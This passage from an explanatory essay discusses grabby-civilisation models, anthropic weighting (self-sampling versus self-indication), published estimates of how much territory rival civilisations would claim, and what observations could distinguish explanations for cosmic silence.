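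Other reference classes give different results. Our early appearance needs no explanation if we count only the civilisations that have appeared by now. But if we count every individual observer, including the members of grabby civilisations, we have to explain why we live outside such civilisations when nearly all observers might live inside them.

Kipping's model shows how much can depend on such choices. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Observers like us can live only in the gaps that expansion has not reached, and a large enough universe always has some gaps, so finding ourselves in one tells us little about how full the universe is. The self-indication assumption instead gives more weight to possible universes with more observers. If civilisations and launches become more common together, the number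 of observers like us is proportional to

λe^(−kλ),

where λ is the launch rate and k depends on the probes' speed and the time available. When launches are rare, so are civilisations, and when launches are common, few gaps remain. The number is greatest when λ = 1/k, at which point the universe is 63% full. That is not far from the grabby model's 40–50%, but both calculations assume that expansion prevents new observers from arising, so neither does much to confirm the other.

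The speed estimate also depends on expansion being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that self-running machines might spread without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy, in which case seeing no signs of expansion is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that the changes expansion causes might be too subtle for anyone to have noticed. Civilisations could then be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might one day find the edges of their territory as long circular arcs across the sky.

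### Would others take what humanity left?

Civilisations would compete for the resources of distant galaxies only if several of them could reach those galaxies. According to an informal estimate published online in 2025, if humanity never left home, about 84% of the territory it might have settled would go to others, or 64% on more cautious assumptions.

The higher figure comes from simulations Tristan Cook ran in 2022, and the lower from a 2019 model by Lukas Finnveden. Both average over possible universes with different numbers of civilisations, so they depend heavily on how much weight each universe gets.

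Suppose that two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the empty one, humanity would settle 100 units of territory that nobody else would ever take. In the crowded one it would settle 10 units, and others would take 95% of them if it did not. If each universe counts in proportion to what humanity would settle there, others would take

(100 × 0 + 10 × 0.95) / 110 = 8.6%.

But the crowded universe might contain 100 times as many exact copies of humanity. If people here treat their decision as evidence of what all the copies will decide, as in Oesterheld's argument for cooperation, the crowded universe counts 100 times as much in the average, which rises to 86%.

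The published 84% uses this second kind of weighting, so it is not the probability that humanity has rivals. The same analysis found that somebody who counts only the effects their choice causes should expect most of the territory to go unclaimed. The analysis left out resources that would decay before others arrived, which would lower the 84%, and the chance that another species on Earth would later take humanity's place, which would raise it.

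In Finnveden's model, resources are highly rival under the weighting that includes copies, and humanity would end up with only about 5% of the territory it could reach. Under the causal weighting, humanity would have most of that territory to itself, and the premise that civilisations come within reach of each other would usually fail. Neither result shows whether civilisations that wanted the same galaxies would divide them or fight.

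### Why silence settles so little

At least four explanations fit our failure to see any civilisations about equally well. Civilisations may be rare, they may choose not to expand, they may be hiding, or they may be expanding too far away for us to see. Suppose each of these starts with a 20% chance, and the last 20% goes to a universe with bright, expanding civilisations nearby. Suppose also that the chance of seeing nothing is 95% if civilisations are rare, 90% if they choose not to expand, 99% if they hide, 90% if they are too far away, and 1% if they are bright and nearby. Seeing nothing then lowers the chance of bright civilisations nearby from 20% to about 0.3%, and raises each of the other four to between 24% and 26%.

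The problem of exceptions discussed earlier also makes restraint and hiding less likely explanations to begin with. Continued silence can't distinguish them from civilisations being rare or distant, but other observations could.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are rare | No trace of life on many planets like Earth | Signs of a second civilisation within a few thousand light years |
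| They choose not to expand | Old industry around one star, and none around its neighbours | Abandoned probes from another star in the Solar System |
| They are hiding | Planets whose signs of technology suddenly vanish, as Kent's argument would suggest | A bright civilisation that has survived for millions of years in a crowded region |
| They are expanding far away | A round region of galaxies with the same unusual infrared glow and a sharp edge | Proof that no probe can survive a journey between galaxies |

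Some of these searches are already possible. Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about 10 million galaxies. They think the best places to look are the outskirts of galaxies that no longer form stars, where little dust or black-hole activity would confuse the result. Astronomers can look for stripped regions by comparing the mass of a galaxy's stars, estimated from their light, with the mass that its internal motions imply. Quiet machines would be easier to find by searching for probes in the Solar System.

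To learn how civilisations treat one another, astronomers would need to find two expanding regions that had met. If the glow of industry stayed just as bright up to the line between them, the two sides would probably have agreed on a border or found attack too difficult. A wide band of ruined or missing stars would suggest a war or a very wasteful race. If one side had destroyed the other's industry and left the territory empty for millions of years, fear would be a better explanation than a shortage of resources.
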